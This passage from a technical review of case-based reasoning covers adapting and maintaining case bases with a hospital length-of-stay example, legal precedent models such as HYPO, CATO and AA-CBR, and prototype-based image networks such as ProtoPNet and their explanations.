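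Smyth and Keane's remedy is *adaptation-guided retrieval*, which checks during retrieval how easily each case can be adapted. Their program Déjà Vu, which designed software for controlling industrial plants, did some of the adaptation in advance as part of this check. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that this also reduced the effort of adaptation. Leake and others instead predict the effort from records of earlier adaptations.

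In the hospital example, this approach would retrieve B and C whichever set of weights the designer preferred. But a case that is easy to adapt can still predict poorly. If the new patient went home after 10 days, A's unadjusted stay of 11 days would have been a closer prediction than either adjusted stay. The method works best when the system has reliable adaptation knowledge, as it may for software designs, where the requirements are explicit.

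Adaptation can also make the retrieved case less convincing. Ye notes that a system with very strong adaptation might succeed with distant cases that users don't find relevant. If the case is meant to explain the answer, it may be better to retrieve a closer one and change it less.

### Checking the answer

CHEF did part of the checking itself by running each recipe through an internal model of cooking. If the model predicted a failure, CHEF identified the cause, repaired the recipe, and stored the conditions so that it could avoid the same failure later. This kind of check depends on the quality of the model, and few fields have one that is good enough.

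The forecast for the 78-year-old is checked against the actual length of stay. Suppose that is 10 days. The adapted forecast of 5.5 days was 4.5 days too low, while the original forecast of 6.9 was only 3.1 too low. Grewenig and colleagues point out that it is often difficult to tell whether retrieval or adaptation caused an error, but here the designer can compare the retrieved stays before and after adjustment. Adjusting for age moved B from 5 days to 7, closer to the actual stay, but adjusting for surgery moved C from 9 days to 4, further from it. The surgery adjustment is therefore the first thing to question.

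A surgeon who reviewed the forecast beforehand might notice that 4 days is too short for a patient like this and change the estimate. If the system records both the new number and the reason for the change, the designer can later decide whether the same reason applies to other patients.

### Storing the new case

The hospital can now store the patient as case H: aged 78, medium frailty, planned surgery, 10-day stay. It has to store the actual stay, not the forecast. Suppose another patient with the same description arrives, and the system retrieves H and B, with B adjusted as before. The forecast is 8.6 days if H was stored with the actual stay of 10 days, but only 6.2 if it was stored with the forecast of 5.5. A system that stores its own forecasts as outcomes repeats its mistakes, and each repetition adds a case that seems to support them.

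H also changes what the system can learn from pairs. H and B differ only in age, but the 16-year gap adds 5 days instead of 2. H and C differ in surgery and by two years of age, and this time the planned patient stayed a day longer than the emergency patient. The adjustments from A, D and E therefore don't seem to suit patients with medium frailty. But H is only one patient, and may have spent several days waiting for a care home place.

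According to Aamodt and Plaza, a system can also widen an existing case to cover the new problem instead of storing a new case. Some systems check whether a new case contradicts those already stored. An expert would need to review any conflict, since the new case could be a mistake or the first sign of an exception.

The outcome of a medical treatment can take months to appear. Aamodt and Plaza let a system use the new case in the meantime, but only if it marks the case as not yet evaluated.

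### When the system's advice becomes its data

Even a correctly recorded case can mislead if the system influenced the decision. Suppose that, of the three stored patients most similar to a new one, two had treatment X and one had treatment Y, so the system recommends X. If doctors follow this advice for the next ten similar patients and the hospital stores them all, the case base will contain 12 patients who had X and one who had Y. The next doctor sees what looks like strong agreement, but only three of those 13 decisions were made without the system. If X is the worse treatment, a system that uses only past treatments, and not their outcomes, will keep recommending it.

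The same can happen with length of stay. If the system forecasts 5.5 days, staff may arrange transport and home care for day six. A patient who would otherwise have stayed eight days then goes home that day, and the forecast looks accurate. The record of the stay doesn't show whether the patient was ready to leave or had to come back a week later.

The hospital can reduce this problem by recording whether the doctor saw the system's advice before deciding. It can then separate the cases in which the doctor had seen the advice, or leave them out of the vote. For a sample of patients, doctors could also write down their own choice before seeing the advice, which would keep adding independent decisions.

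### Coverage, redundancy and deletion

Storing every case eventually makes a system slower. Smyth and Keane (1995) discuss this in *Remembering To Forget* as the *utility problem*, in which searching for knowledge takes more effort than using it saves. Early cases save a lot of adaptation because they cover new kinds of problem. Later cases increasingly resemble those already stored, so each saves less adaptation but still adds to the search. According to Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, under reasonable general assumptions, a growing case base will reach a size at which each new case adds more time than it saves.

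Deleting cases is the obvious remedy, but it can permanently reduce a system's *competence*, the range of problems it can solve. CASEY could fall back on its causal model, so losing a case mainly made it slower. A system without such a model may lose the ability to solve some problems. Smyth and Keane's deletion policy is meant to protect competence by keeping *pivotal* cases, which no other case can replace, and deleting replaceable ones.

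Suppose that, among the six hospital patients, one case covers another if it predicts the other's stay to within a day after the original adjustments for age and surgery. A, D and E all cover one another. For example, A's 11 days plus 5 for emergency surgery minus 2 for age gives D's 14 exactly. No other case covers B, C or H. The policy would therefore allow the hospital to delete two of A, D and E, but not B, C or H.

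This result has two problems. The adjustments came from A, D and E, so they were bound to fit those patients, and deleting two of them would remove the evidence for the adjustments. The policy also protects H because it doesn't fit the others, and would do so even if H's 10 days were a typing error. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* found that Smyth and Keane's method is sensitive to such noisy cases. Methods that filter out noise risk the opposite mistake, since a rare but genuine patient can look like an error. Often only an expert who can check the original record can tell the difference.

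Tests of maintenance methods show benefits, but the results depend on what researchers measure. *Remembering to Add* reports that Smyth and Keane's policy improved competence and outperformed several earlier deletion strategies. The paper itself proposes building a case base by choosing which cases to add, rather than which to delete. *Remembering Why to Remember* (Leake and Wilson, 2000) found that a small, competent case base doesn't always perform well, especially when some problems are more common than others. A hospital that sees hip fractures every day and a rare tumour once a year might reasonably keep many similar hip cases, because a closer match needs less adaptation.

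In *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, Schack (2023) tested four alternatives to deleting whole cases. One deletes only parts of a case, so a hospital could remove a large scan but keep the rest of the record. Another first deletes the parts that adaptation could restore. A third adds cases in unexplored areas before choosing what to delete, and the fourth looks for cases likely to be useful for future problems. Compared with suitable baselines, these methods generally improved competence or solution quality, or reduced the effort adaptation required. But a system that creates new cases by adapting old ones should label them clearly, because a doctor could otherwise mistake an invented patient for a real one.

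### Outdated cases

Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that problems recur, but both assumptions can stop being true over time. *Concept drift* means that the right answer to the same problem changes. For example, a new surgical technique might halve patients' recovery time, making forecasts based on older cases far too long. *Problem-distribution drift* means that the problems themselves change. If a new clinic starts referring patients in their nineties, the old records are still accurate, but few of them resemble the new patients. Schack also lists *adversarial drift*, in which someone deliberately changes their behaviour to defeat the system, as spammers do when they reword their messages.

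These changes call for different responses. After the new technique arrives, the hospital should delete the older cases, mark them as outdated or adjust their outcomes. For the patients in their nineties, it needs more cases instead, perhaps from another hospital that already treats such patients. Deleting cases simply because they are old can be a mistake, since a record from 15 years ago may be the only example of a rare condition.

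Someone also has to decide when to look for these problems. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe systems that run maintenance at regular intervals, when retrieval becomes too slow, or when a person starts it. Some researchers add a *review* step to the usual cycle to monitor the quality of the system's knowledge, and a *restore* step to repair it. A hospital could review its system by comparing recent forecasts with actual stays each month. If the errors grow, the dates on the retrieved cases may show whether old practice is the cause.

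Changing the case base can also affect other parts of the system. If the hospital deletes E, both original adjustments lose their source. If it has trained a neural network on pairs that include E, the network will keep what it learned from E until someone retrains it, even though doctors can no longer retrieve the record.

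## How legal models compare cases by reasons instead of scores

In the hospital example, an age gap of 16 years lowers the similarity between two patients by the same amount whichever one is older. But if a younger, fitter patient needed ten days in hospital, there is even more reason to expect a long stay for an older, frailer one. Lawyers compare cases this way, by asking which side each difference helps.

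HYPO, a program from the 1980s, did the same for American trade-secret law, in which a company (the plaintiff) complains that a competitor (the defendant) misused its confidential information. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) shows HYPO arguing both sides of a case in which the plaintiff is Crown Industries, which made power packs for automatic doors. HYPO first argues for the defendant by citing *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff lost after disclosing its secrets to outsiders, as Crown had done. It then argues for Crown that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* told 100 outsiders while Crown told only a few, and cites *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite telling 6,000. Finally, it responds for the defendant that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not.

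The court in the real Crown case also relied on *Midland-Ross*. HYPO doesn't name a winner, because in Ashley and Rissland's view "there seldom is one right answer" in such fields, but it suggests how changed facts would affect the argument. If Crown's outsiders had promised secrecy, *Data General* would become the closest precedent and Crown's position would be much stronger.

### From dimensions to factors

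HYPO described its 33 cases along 13 *dimensions*, such as the number of outsiders told the secret, each ranging from good for the plaintiff to good for the defendant. Its successor CATO, which taught law students to distinguish cases, used 26 *factors*, 13 for each side. A factor is a feature that a case either has or lacks and that counts as a reason for one side. Its absence usually isn't a reason for the other side. For example, a bribe paid by the defendant helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant.

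An analyst reads the facts and assigns the factors, and CATO uses only the resulting list. Bench-Capon points out in *HYPO'S Legacy* that the analyst therefore decides where a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other, whereas in HYPO this could be left open to argument. The factors also have to be defined precisely. For example, CATO has one factor for information that someone *could* obtain by reverse engineering and another for information that the defendant actually obtained that way. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) uses this distinction to look for signs of factors inside language models.

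### One new case and two precedents

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, works through a small invented example with CATO's factors:

| Case | Reasons for the plaintiff | Reasons for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Plaintiff took security measures; defendant used deception | Plaintiff told outsiders; information available elsewhere | Plaintiff |
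| *NoMeasures* | Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff told outsiders; information available elsewhere | Defendant |
| *Bribed* (new) | Plaintiff took security measures; defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff told outsiders; reverse engineering possible | Undecided |

The plaintiff opens by citing *Deceived*. In both cases the plaintiff took security measures but told outsiders, and the plaintiff in *Deceived* won.

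The defendant can *distinguish* this precedent, which means pointing to a difference that makes the new case weaker for the plaintiff. *Deceived* involved deception and the new case doesn't, and only the new information is open to reverse engineering. Two other differences don't help the defendant. The bribe is an extra reason for the plaintiff, and the new information, unlike that in *Deceived*, isn't available elsewhere.

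The defendant can also offer *NoMeasures* as a *counterexample*, a precedent decided for the other side that matches the new case at least as well. *NoMeasures* and *Deceived* each share two factors with the new case.

The plaintiff then answers each point. Bribery can take the place of deception, since both are improper ways to get information. Reverse engineering can be matched with a fact in *Deceived*, where the information was available from other sources. Both give a competitor a legitimate way to get the information, and the plaintiff in *Deceived* still won. *NoMeasures* is different because that plaintiff took no security measures.

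A simple numeric measure would handle this example badly. If it divides the number of shared factors by the number that appear in either case, *Deceived* scores 2/6, or 0.33, and *NoMeasures* scores 2/5, or 0.40. A nearest-neighbour system would therefore predict a win for the defendant, even though two of the three differences between *NoMeasures* and the new case favour the plaintiff.

The plaintiff could also argue that the bribe makes up for the possibility of reverse engineering. Bench-Capon finds such replies implausible, because the two factors concern different questions. CATO avoids this by arranging its factors in a hierarchy, so that a reply is more persuasive when the factors are close together in it. The top level contains the issues a court has to settle, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret and whether the defendant used improper means.

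Sorting the argument by issue shortens it. Bribery is enough to establish improper means, so the lack of deception no longer matters. The harder issue is whether information can be a trade secret if others could reverse-engineer it. On this issue, Bench-Capon cites a real case, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, about the recipe for a drink, Lynchburg Lemonade. The court held that being easy to copy did not by itself stop the recipe from being a trade secret. Someone who rejects the conclusion in *Bribed* can dispute that step without disputing the rest, which is harder to do with a score of 0.40.

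### When a precedent forces the outcome

HYPO and CATO produce arguments, but a court also needs to know when it has no choice. The philosopher John Horty turned this into a rule of *precedential constraint*. Prakken (2025), in *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications*, gives the basic form, known as the result model. Suppose one side won an earlier case. It must also win a new case if

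- the new case has every factor for that side that the earlier case had, and
- the earlier case had every factor against that side that the new case has.

A precedent decides a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent and no stronger for the other side. The losing side then has no difference it can use to distinguish the two cases. If neither side has such a precedent, the court may decide either way.

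*Deceived* would force a win for a plaintiff who took security measures, faced both deception and bribery, and whose only weakness was the disclosure to outsiders. It doesn't force one in *Bribed*, which lacks deception and adds reverse engineering. *NoMeasures* doesn't force a win for the defendant either, because the plaintiff in *Bribed* took security measures and the information isn't available elsewhere. So neither precedent decides *Bribed*, although the plaintiff seemed to have the stronger argument.

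Past decisions often leave a new case open. Thirteen factors per side allow 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations for each side and about 67 million pairings, but CATO had 148 cases. Each decision also settles every case that is stronger for the winner, but Bench-Capon expects that even all the cases ever decided would leave gaps. When researchers used a version of HYPO to predict trade-secret decisions, it was right 127 times, wrong 9 times, and gave no answer 50 times. A later program, IBP, first decided each issue from the factors and then combined the results using legal rules. It was right 170 times, wrong 15 times, and gave no answer once.

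Horty's other version, the *reason model*, applies a precedent to more cases because a new case needs to share only the winner's factors that the court relied on. The plaintiff in *Mason* had a unique product, but the court didn't mention this when it discussed copying. Under the reason model, a later plaintiff without a unique product can still use *Mason* on that point. However, someone has to read the judgment and decide which factors the court relied on, and lawyers may disagree about that.

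The result model also works with dimensions. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) uses the risk of reoffending as an example, and assumes that risk rises with the number of previous offences and falls with age. If a 30-year-old with five offences counts as high-risk, so must a 24-year-old with ten. That precedent doesn't settle the case of a 45-year-old with seven, who has more offences but is older.

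This approach needs no weights, but an increase along any one dimension must always favour the same outcome. That doesn't hold in every case. For example, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together make it more attractive. One of the datasets that van Woerkom and colleagues tested concerned a fictional benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital. Living far away counted against claimants whose spouse was an in-patient but in favour of those whose spouse was an out-patient, so no single ordering of distance was right for both groups.

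### Exceptional cases and conflicting precedents

Under this rule, one unusual case can have far more influence than in a nearest-neighbour system, where it would be only one of several neighbours. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the rule to 5,873 records of people whom COMPAS had assessed, using whether each person reoffended as the outcome. One 49-year-old woman with no previous offences had reoffended. Almost everyone else had more signs of risk than she did, so her record alone forced a prediction of reoffending for nearly 5,000 people. The record of a 23-year-old man who had 11 previous offences but did not reoffend forced the opposite prediction for 4,036. Only 8% of the records had an outcome that no other record contradicted.

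According to the researchers, the contradictions arise because people who reoffend, or refrain from it, aren't trying to be consistent with earlier offenders. When they reduced the data to age and previous offences and replaced the real outcomes with the outputs of a simple risk rule, the contradictions disappeared. Precedential constraint therefore seems better suited to predicting decisions by people who try to treat like cases alike than to predicting events such as a crime or a recovery.

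Courts also contradict one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and another requires a ruling for the defendant, so the facts alone can't settle the new case. A system then needs a policy, such as following the higher court, following the later decision, or passing the case to a person. The Dutch police have used the result model to help classify web shops, with a person involved in the decision.

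The choice of policy matters a great deal, as a Dutch test on fitness to drive showed. The country's driving licence office had ruled out machine learning because it wasn't transparent or explainable. Joep Nouwens, a master's student, compared four ways of predicting the office's decisions from 15,843 past cases with 123 dimensions, keeping a fifth of the cases for testing. Prakken reports these results:

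| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow the numerically most similar case | 92% |
| Precedential constraint; if unsettled, use numeric similarity | 91% |
| Precedential constraint; if unsettled, predict "fit" | 70% |
| Precedential constraint; if unsettled, predict "unfit" | 64% |

The last three methods differ only in cases where the precedents allow both decisions or force both. The three figures are compatible only if such cases made up roughly half to two thirds of the test. More than half of the correct answers behind the 91% must then have come from numeric similarity, so the legal rule contributed less to the accuracy than that figure suggests. Prakken also warns that accurate predictions don't show that a model is legally correct unless it uses the same knowledge as people and reasons with it in the same way.

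### Past cases that attack one another

A newer method, *abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning* (AA-CBR), always gives an answer. Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced it in 2016. It starts from a default outcome and treats each past case as a possible exception. One case *attacks* another if it has the opposite outcome and all the other's factors plus at least one more. If several cases with the same outcome could attack the same case, only those closest to it do. The method removes every past case that has a factor the new case lacks.

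The program then accepts each case that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those cases attack, and repeats this with the remaining cases. If it accepts the default, it predicts the default outcome, and otherwise it predicts the opposite.

*Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) illustrates this with a homicide example. The default outcome is "not guilty", and in the only past case, a defendant who committed homicide was found guilty. For a new defendant who killed in self-defence, AA-CBR predicts "guilty" because the past case attacks the default and nothing attacks the past case. If the court acquits and the system stores that decision, the new case becomes an exception that defeats the first, and AA-CBR predicts "not guilty" for the next defendant who killed in self-defence.

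The result model would have left the first self-defence case open, because self-defence is a reason for the defendant that the earlier case lacked. AA-CBR doesn't record which side a factor favours, so self-defence had no effect on its answer until a past case included it. This leaves experts less to specify, but the system can give a definite answer where a lawyer would see an obvious distinction.

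Another weakness is that some past cases may have no influence at all. Gould, de Olim Gaul and Toni (2025), in *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*, show this with a new patient who eats five fruits a day, drinks plenty of water, exceeds the recommended calories and often eats fatty food. The default is an unhealthy diet, and there are four past patients:

| Past patient | Features | Diet |
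|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fruit | Healthy |
| 2 | Fruit, too many calories | Unhealthy |
| 3 | Fruit, too many calories, water | Healthy |
| 4 | Fruit, too many calories, fatty food | Unhealthy |

Patient 3 defeats patient 2, so patient 1 can defeat the default, and AA-CBR predicts a healthy diet. Patient 4 doesn't affect the prediction. It can't attack patient 1 because patient 2 is closer, and it can't attack patient 3 because it lacks the water.

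Gould and colleagues address this by letting cases with the same outcome *support* one another. Patient 4 now supports patient 2, and the system treats this as an attack by patient 4 on patient 1. This defeats patient 1, so the default stands and the prediction changes to unhealthy. The researchers prove that every past case now has a path to the default, if the default is the least exceptional case. They also prefer the new answer because more of the evidence favours it, but the four patients are evenly split, so that is true only if the default counts as evidence. They haven't yet tested whether supports make predictions more accurate.

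Another extension, *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024), lets users add their own preferences. *Deep Arguing* (2026) combines the method with a neural network, so it can work on images, for which nobody has written down factors. Past cases attack and support one another with varying strength, and the system predicts the class whose argument ends up strongest. A user could still see which cases opposed each other, but might not be able to tell why the network made one of them strong.

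### Language models that find the factors

Reading every old case and listing its factors takes experts a lot of work. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* proposes a system, AAM-CBR, that leaves the old cases as ordinary text and needs a list of factors only for the new case. For each old case, a language model judges whether the list covers everything relevant in the text. If the list does, the model identifies which of its factors the old case contains, and AA-CBR uses the results to make the prediction.

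The researchers tested this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, five for approval (such as stable employment) and five for rejection (such as missed payments). They made 50 test sets, each with ten past applications and five new ones. For comparison, they gave a language model all the past applications and the new one in a single prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue from them. These are the results for GPT-4o when the default was rejection:

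| Factors in the new application | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions | AAM-CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 64% | 24% |
| 7 | 56% | 66% | 42% |
| 8 | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| 9 | 36% | 22% | 84% |
| 10 | 18% | 28% | 98% |

The percentages measure how often each method gave the answer that AA-CBR would give if it knew the true factors, not how often it was right about whether the bank should have approved the card. The researchers conclude that language models need help from a formal method when a case has many factors. With a single prompt, the models sometimes just counted the factors for and against, even when told not to consider which side a factor favoured.

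AAM-CBR's improvement as factors were added can be explained by the disappearance of the hardest judgement, which is deciding which old applications are relevant. An old application is relevant only if the new one has all of its factors. When the new application has six of the ten factors, about one old application in 16 is relevant, and the language models tended to label too many as relevant. When it has all ten, which is the setting that produced the 98%, every old application is relevant, so a model that labelled everything relevant would make no mistakes at that step.

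The models also made mistakes in picking out the factors. They got the full list right only about 80% of the time for relevant cases, even though the researchers had kept only descriptions from which a model had already recovered the right factors. Real loan files would be messier. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Someone would still have to draw up the ten factors, which the researchers did themselves.

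## Neural networks that predict by comparison with learned prototypes

Rudin and colleagues distinguish tabular data, where each attribute (such as a patient's age) means something by itself, from raw data such as images and sound, where a single pixel or bit doesn't. An analyst can reduce a credit card application to ten factors, but nobody can do the same with the pixels of a photograph. If a bird moves slightly to the left, a pixel that showed the bird may show a leaf instead. A measure that compared photographs pixel by pixel could easily rate a sparrow as closer to a finch on the same branch than to another sparrow in flight.

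A neural network gets around this by turning the image into an embedding, and the system then measures distances between embeddings. Mathisen and colleagues used the same two steps for tabular cases. The approach also works for other raw data, such as DNA. In *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) identify 516 insect species using one network for photographs and another for DNA sequences. Collecting DNA is expensive and often means capturing or killing the insect, so their system also determines when the photograph is enough. Its accuracy was comparable to that of models that always use both.

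### From a photograph to a class score

Many current systems descend from ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. Its first part is the *backbone*, an ordinary image-recognition network without its final layers. The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of up to 512 numbers at each position. Each list, z, is the embedding of roughly one patch of the photograph.

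A prototype, p, is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, or 2,000 in all. It compares every prototype with every patch:

similarity(z, p) = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between z and p, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best of the 49 scores, known as the prototype's *activation*:

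activation of p = highest similarity(z, p) over all patches z

A final linear layer combines the activations, a₁ to aₘ, into a score for each species:

score for a species = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

The network predicts the species with the highest score. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow activates the prototype for that species' head at 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head at 1.447. With natural logarithms, the formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

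ProtoPNet can also show where in a photograph it found the match. According to *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), the network enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and displays the enlarged grid as a heat map. The user sees the highlighted part of the new photograph beside the training patch it matched.

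### How the network learns its prototypes

Nobody tells ProtoPNet what a beak or a wing is. It learns from photographs labelled only with the species, in three stages. In the first, it adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to reduce

loss = classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each cost counts. To calculate the cluster cost, the program finds the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of the right species, and averages this over all photographs. Reducing it gives every photograph at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of the wrong species, with a minus sign, so reducing it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

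During this stage, the weights in the last layer stay fixed at their initial values, which are 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species.

In the second stage, *projection*, the program replaces each prototype, a list of numbers that may not match any real image, with the nearest patch embedding from the training photographs of its species. The program can then display the patch that embedding came from as the prototype. Moving the prototypes can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the correct species' score can fall if the prototypes move only a little. In the third stage, the program adjusts only the last layer's weights.

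### From ProtoPNet to ProtoQuant and OPAL

Later designs changed most of these parts. ProtoPShare and ProtoPool let several classes use the same prototype, ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and TesNet compares embeddings by the angle between them instead of the distance. PIP-Net treats each position in a patch's list of numbers as a prototype instead of using separate prototype vectors, and the numbers for one patch must add up to 1.

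*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves a pretrained backbone unchanged and learns a *codebook* of prototypes, usually ten times as many as there are classes. Training moves each prototype towards the patch embeddings closest to it. A new final layer then learns how much each prototype counts towards each class, using no negative weights. Leaving the backbone unchanged nearly halves the training time.

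*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reverses this approach by fixing the prototypes before training and then training the backbone to fit them. Each class gets five positions in the output. At every point in the image, the values across all positions sum to 1, so one patch can't strongly support several prototypes at once. Training takes a single stage and needs no cluster or separation loss.

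The table compares these networks with opaque ones. All use a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone. The first four columns of results come from Carretero and colleagues and the last two from Janusz and colleagues.

| Dataset | Opaque | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net | OPAL | Opaque | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB, 200 species) | 84.2% | 79.2% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Cars (196 models) | 87.8% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
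| Dogs (120 breeds) | 85.3% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Flowers (102 types) | 95.6% | 92.1% | 91.8% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 91.0% | 80.9% | 92.0% | 92.8% | – | – |

OPAL is more accurate than its opaque baseline on all five datasets, but the baseline may be weak. On birds, Carretero and colleagues report 84.2% for the opaque network and 85.6% for OPAL, while the ProtoQuant paper reports 88.4% for the opaque network. The two baselines differ more with another backbone, ResNet-50. Carretero and colleagues report 72.6% for the opaque network and 80.8% for OPAL, while the ProtoQuant paper reports 84.5% for the opaque network. So using prototypes sacrifices little accuracy on these datasets, but whether it improves accuracy depends on how well the researchers trained the opaque network.

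Janusz and colleagues also tested ProtoQuant on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, which most earlier prototype networks handled poorly. ProtoQuant scored 77.9% with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the opaque version. With two larger backbones, it scored 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points lower than the opaque versions.

The newer prototypes are less closely connected to past cases. In ProtoPNet, a prototype is one patch of one training photograph. A ProtoQuant prototype is closer to an average of many patches, and the program illustrates it with the nearest training patches, which on ImageNet can come from several categories. OPAL's prototypes exist before the network has processed any images. OPAL can show which patch of the new photograph activated each prototype, but the patches it displays from other photographs are only illustrations. It doesn't compare the new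 photograph with them to make its prediction, so the usual argument for case-based interpretability doesn't apply.

### Whether a close match looks alike

Even when the prototype is a real patch, a person may not see why it matched, because distance in the embedding depends on what the backbone learned from the class labels. ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls patches from the same species towards the same prototypes whether or not they look alike. A wing could end up close to a tail, or to a branch that the species often sits on.

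One test is whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the body. Janusz and colleagues report a purity score for this, based on bird photographs in which people have labelled the parts. A score of 1 would mean perfect consistency. On test photographs, ProtoPNet scores 0.46, ProtoQuant 0.47 and ProtoTree 0.14. PIP-Net scores 0.93, but it uses a finer 28 by 28 grid and adjusts the whole backbone. With a 7 by 7 grid and most of the backbone frozen, its score falls to 0.34.

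Even when the network matches the right part, such as two heads, the user can't tell from the patches whether colour, shape or texture made them similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* adds a separate method to explain the prototypes that ProtoPNet has learned, although a model that is interpretable by design shouldn't need one. Two images that look the same to a person can also be far apart in the embedding. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that noise and JPEG compression artefacts can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

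The heat map can also mislead about where the evidence came from. The layers of a deep network mix information from neighbouring areas, so each of the 49 embeddings can depend on much more of the photograph than its own square. Changing something outside the highlighted area can therefore change the match.

On a benchmark that makes small changes to bird photographs, Janusz and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, while ProtoQuant's fell only from 87.9% to 86.2% with one backbone and from 85.2% to 84.9% with another. With the second backbone, ProtoQuant's activations barely changed, but the location highlighted in its heat maps moved almost as much as ProtoPNet's (20.3 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 24.0). The researchers attribute this shift to inaccurate methods of drawing the heat maps. If they are right, a heat map can misplace the evidence for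 a prediction even when the prediction is stable.

### Two penguins with the same explanation

ProtoPNet adds up the activations of all its prototypes but usually shows only the strongest few. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use an invented example to show how this can mislead. A network with five prototypes has to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins:

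| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, first image | Activation, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the emperor scores 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal scores 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If it shows only one prototype, its explanation is that the bird has a royal's beak. In the second image, the royal's beak is still the strongest match, with an activation of 8, but the two emperor prototypes match much more strongly than before. The royal still scores 115 but the emperor now scores 137, so the network predicts an emperor penguin, even though the same explanation fits both images.

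### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

Soria and colleagues propose *abductive latent explanations*, which list facts about an image's embedding that guarantee the model's prediction. The model must assign the same class to any image for which those facts hold.

The simplest way to find one is to add prototypes in order of activation until no other class can win. Suppose the list for the first penguin contains only the royal's beak, at 8. Every other activation could then be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the royal, the first three prototypes are all at 8 and the crests are at 0. The emperor then scores 80 + 80 + 56 = 216 and the royal 40 + 80 = 120, so the list isn't enough to rule out the emperor.

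The next strongest prototype is the emperor's neck patch, at 3. Once it is on the list, the remaining activations can't exceed 3. The worst case is now 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 for the emperor and 15 + 80 = 95 for the royal. The royal scores higher whatever the exact values are, so these two facts are a sufficient explanation. The second fact is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs on the list because the user needs to know how weak that evidence was.

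A second method uses distances. If a patch is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 10 units from a second, the patch must be between 9 and 11 units from the second prototype. Each known distance therefore limits many unknown ones. The program adds pairs of patches and prototypes until the class is certain, then removes every pair it doesn't need.

These explanations are long for real networks. The table gives the average number of prototypes the first method needed for ProtoPNet. Each network started with ten prototypes per class.

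| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed on average | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 9 | 9 | – |
| Cars | 1,960 | 25 | 12 | 141 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41 | 37 | 62 |
| Pets | 370 | 78 | 68 | 123 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239 | 217 | 352 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 288 | 194 | 526 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 897 | 868 | 941 |

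Showing the ten strongest prototypes was usually not enough, except for the digits. The distance method gave shorter lists for the digits and CIFAR-10, but for birds it needed an average of more than 10,000 pairs. Wrong predictions needed longer lists, so a long list might be a sign that a prediction is doubtful.

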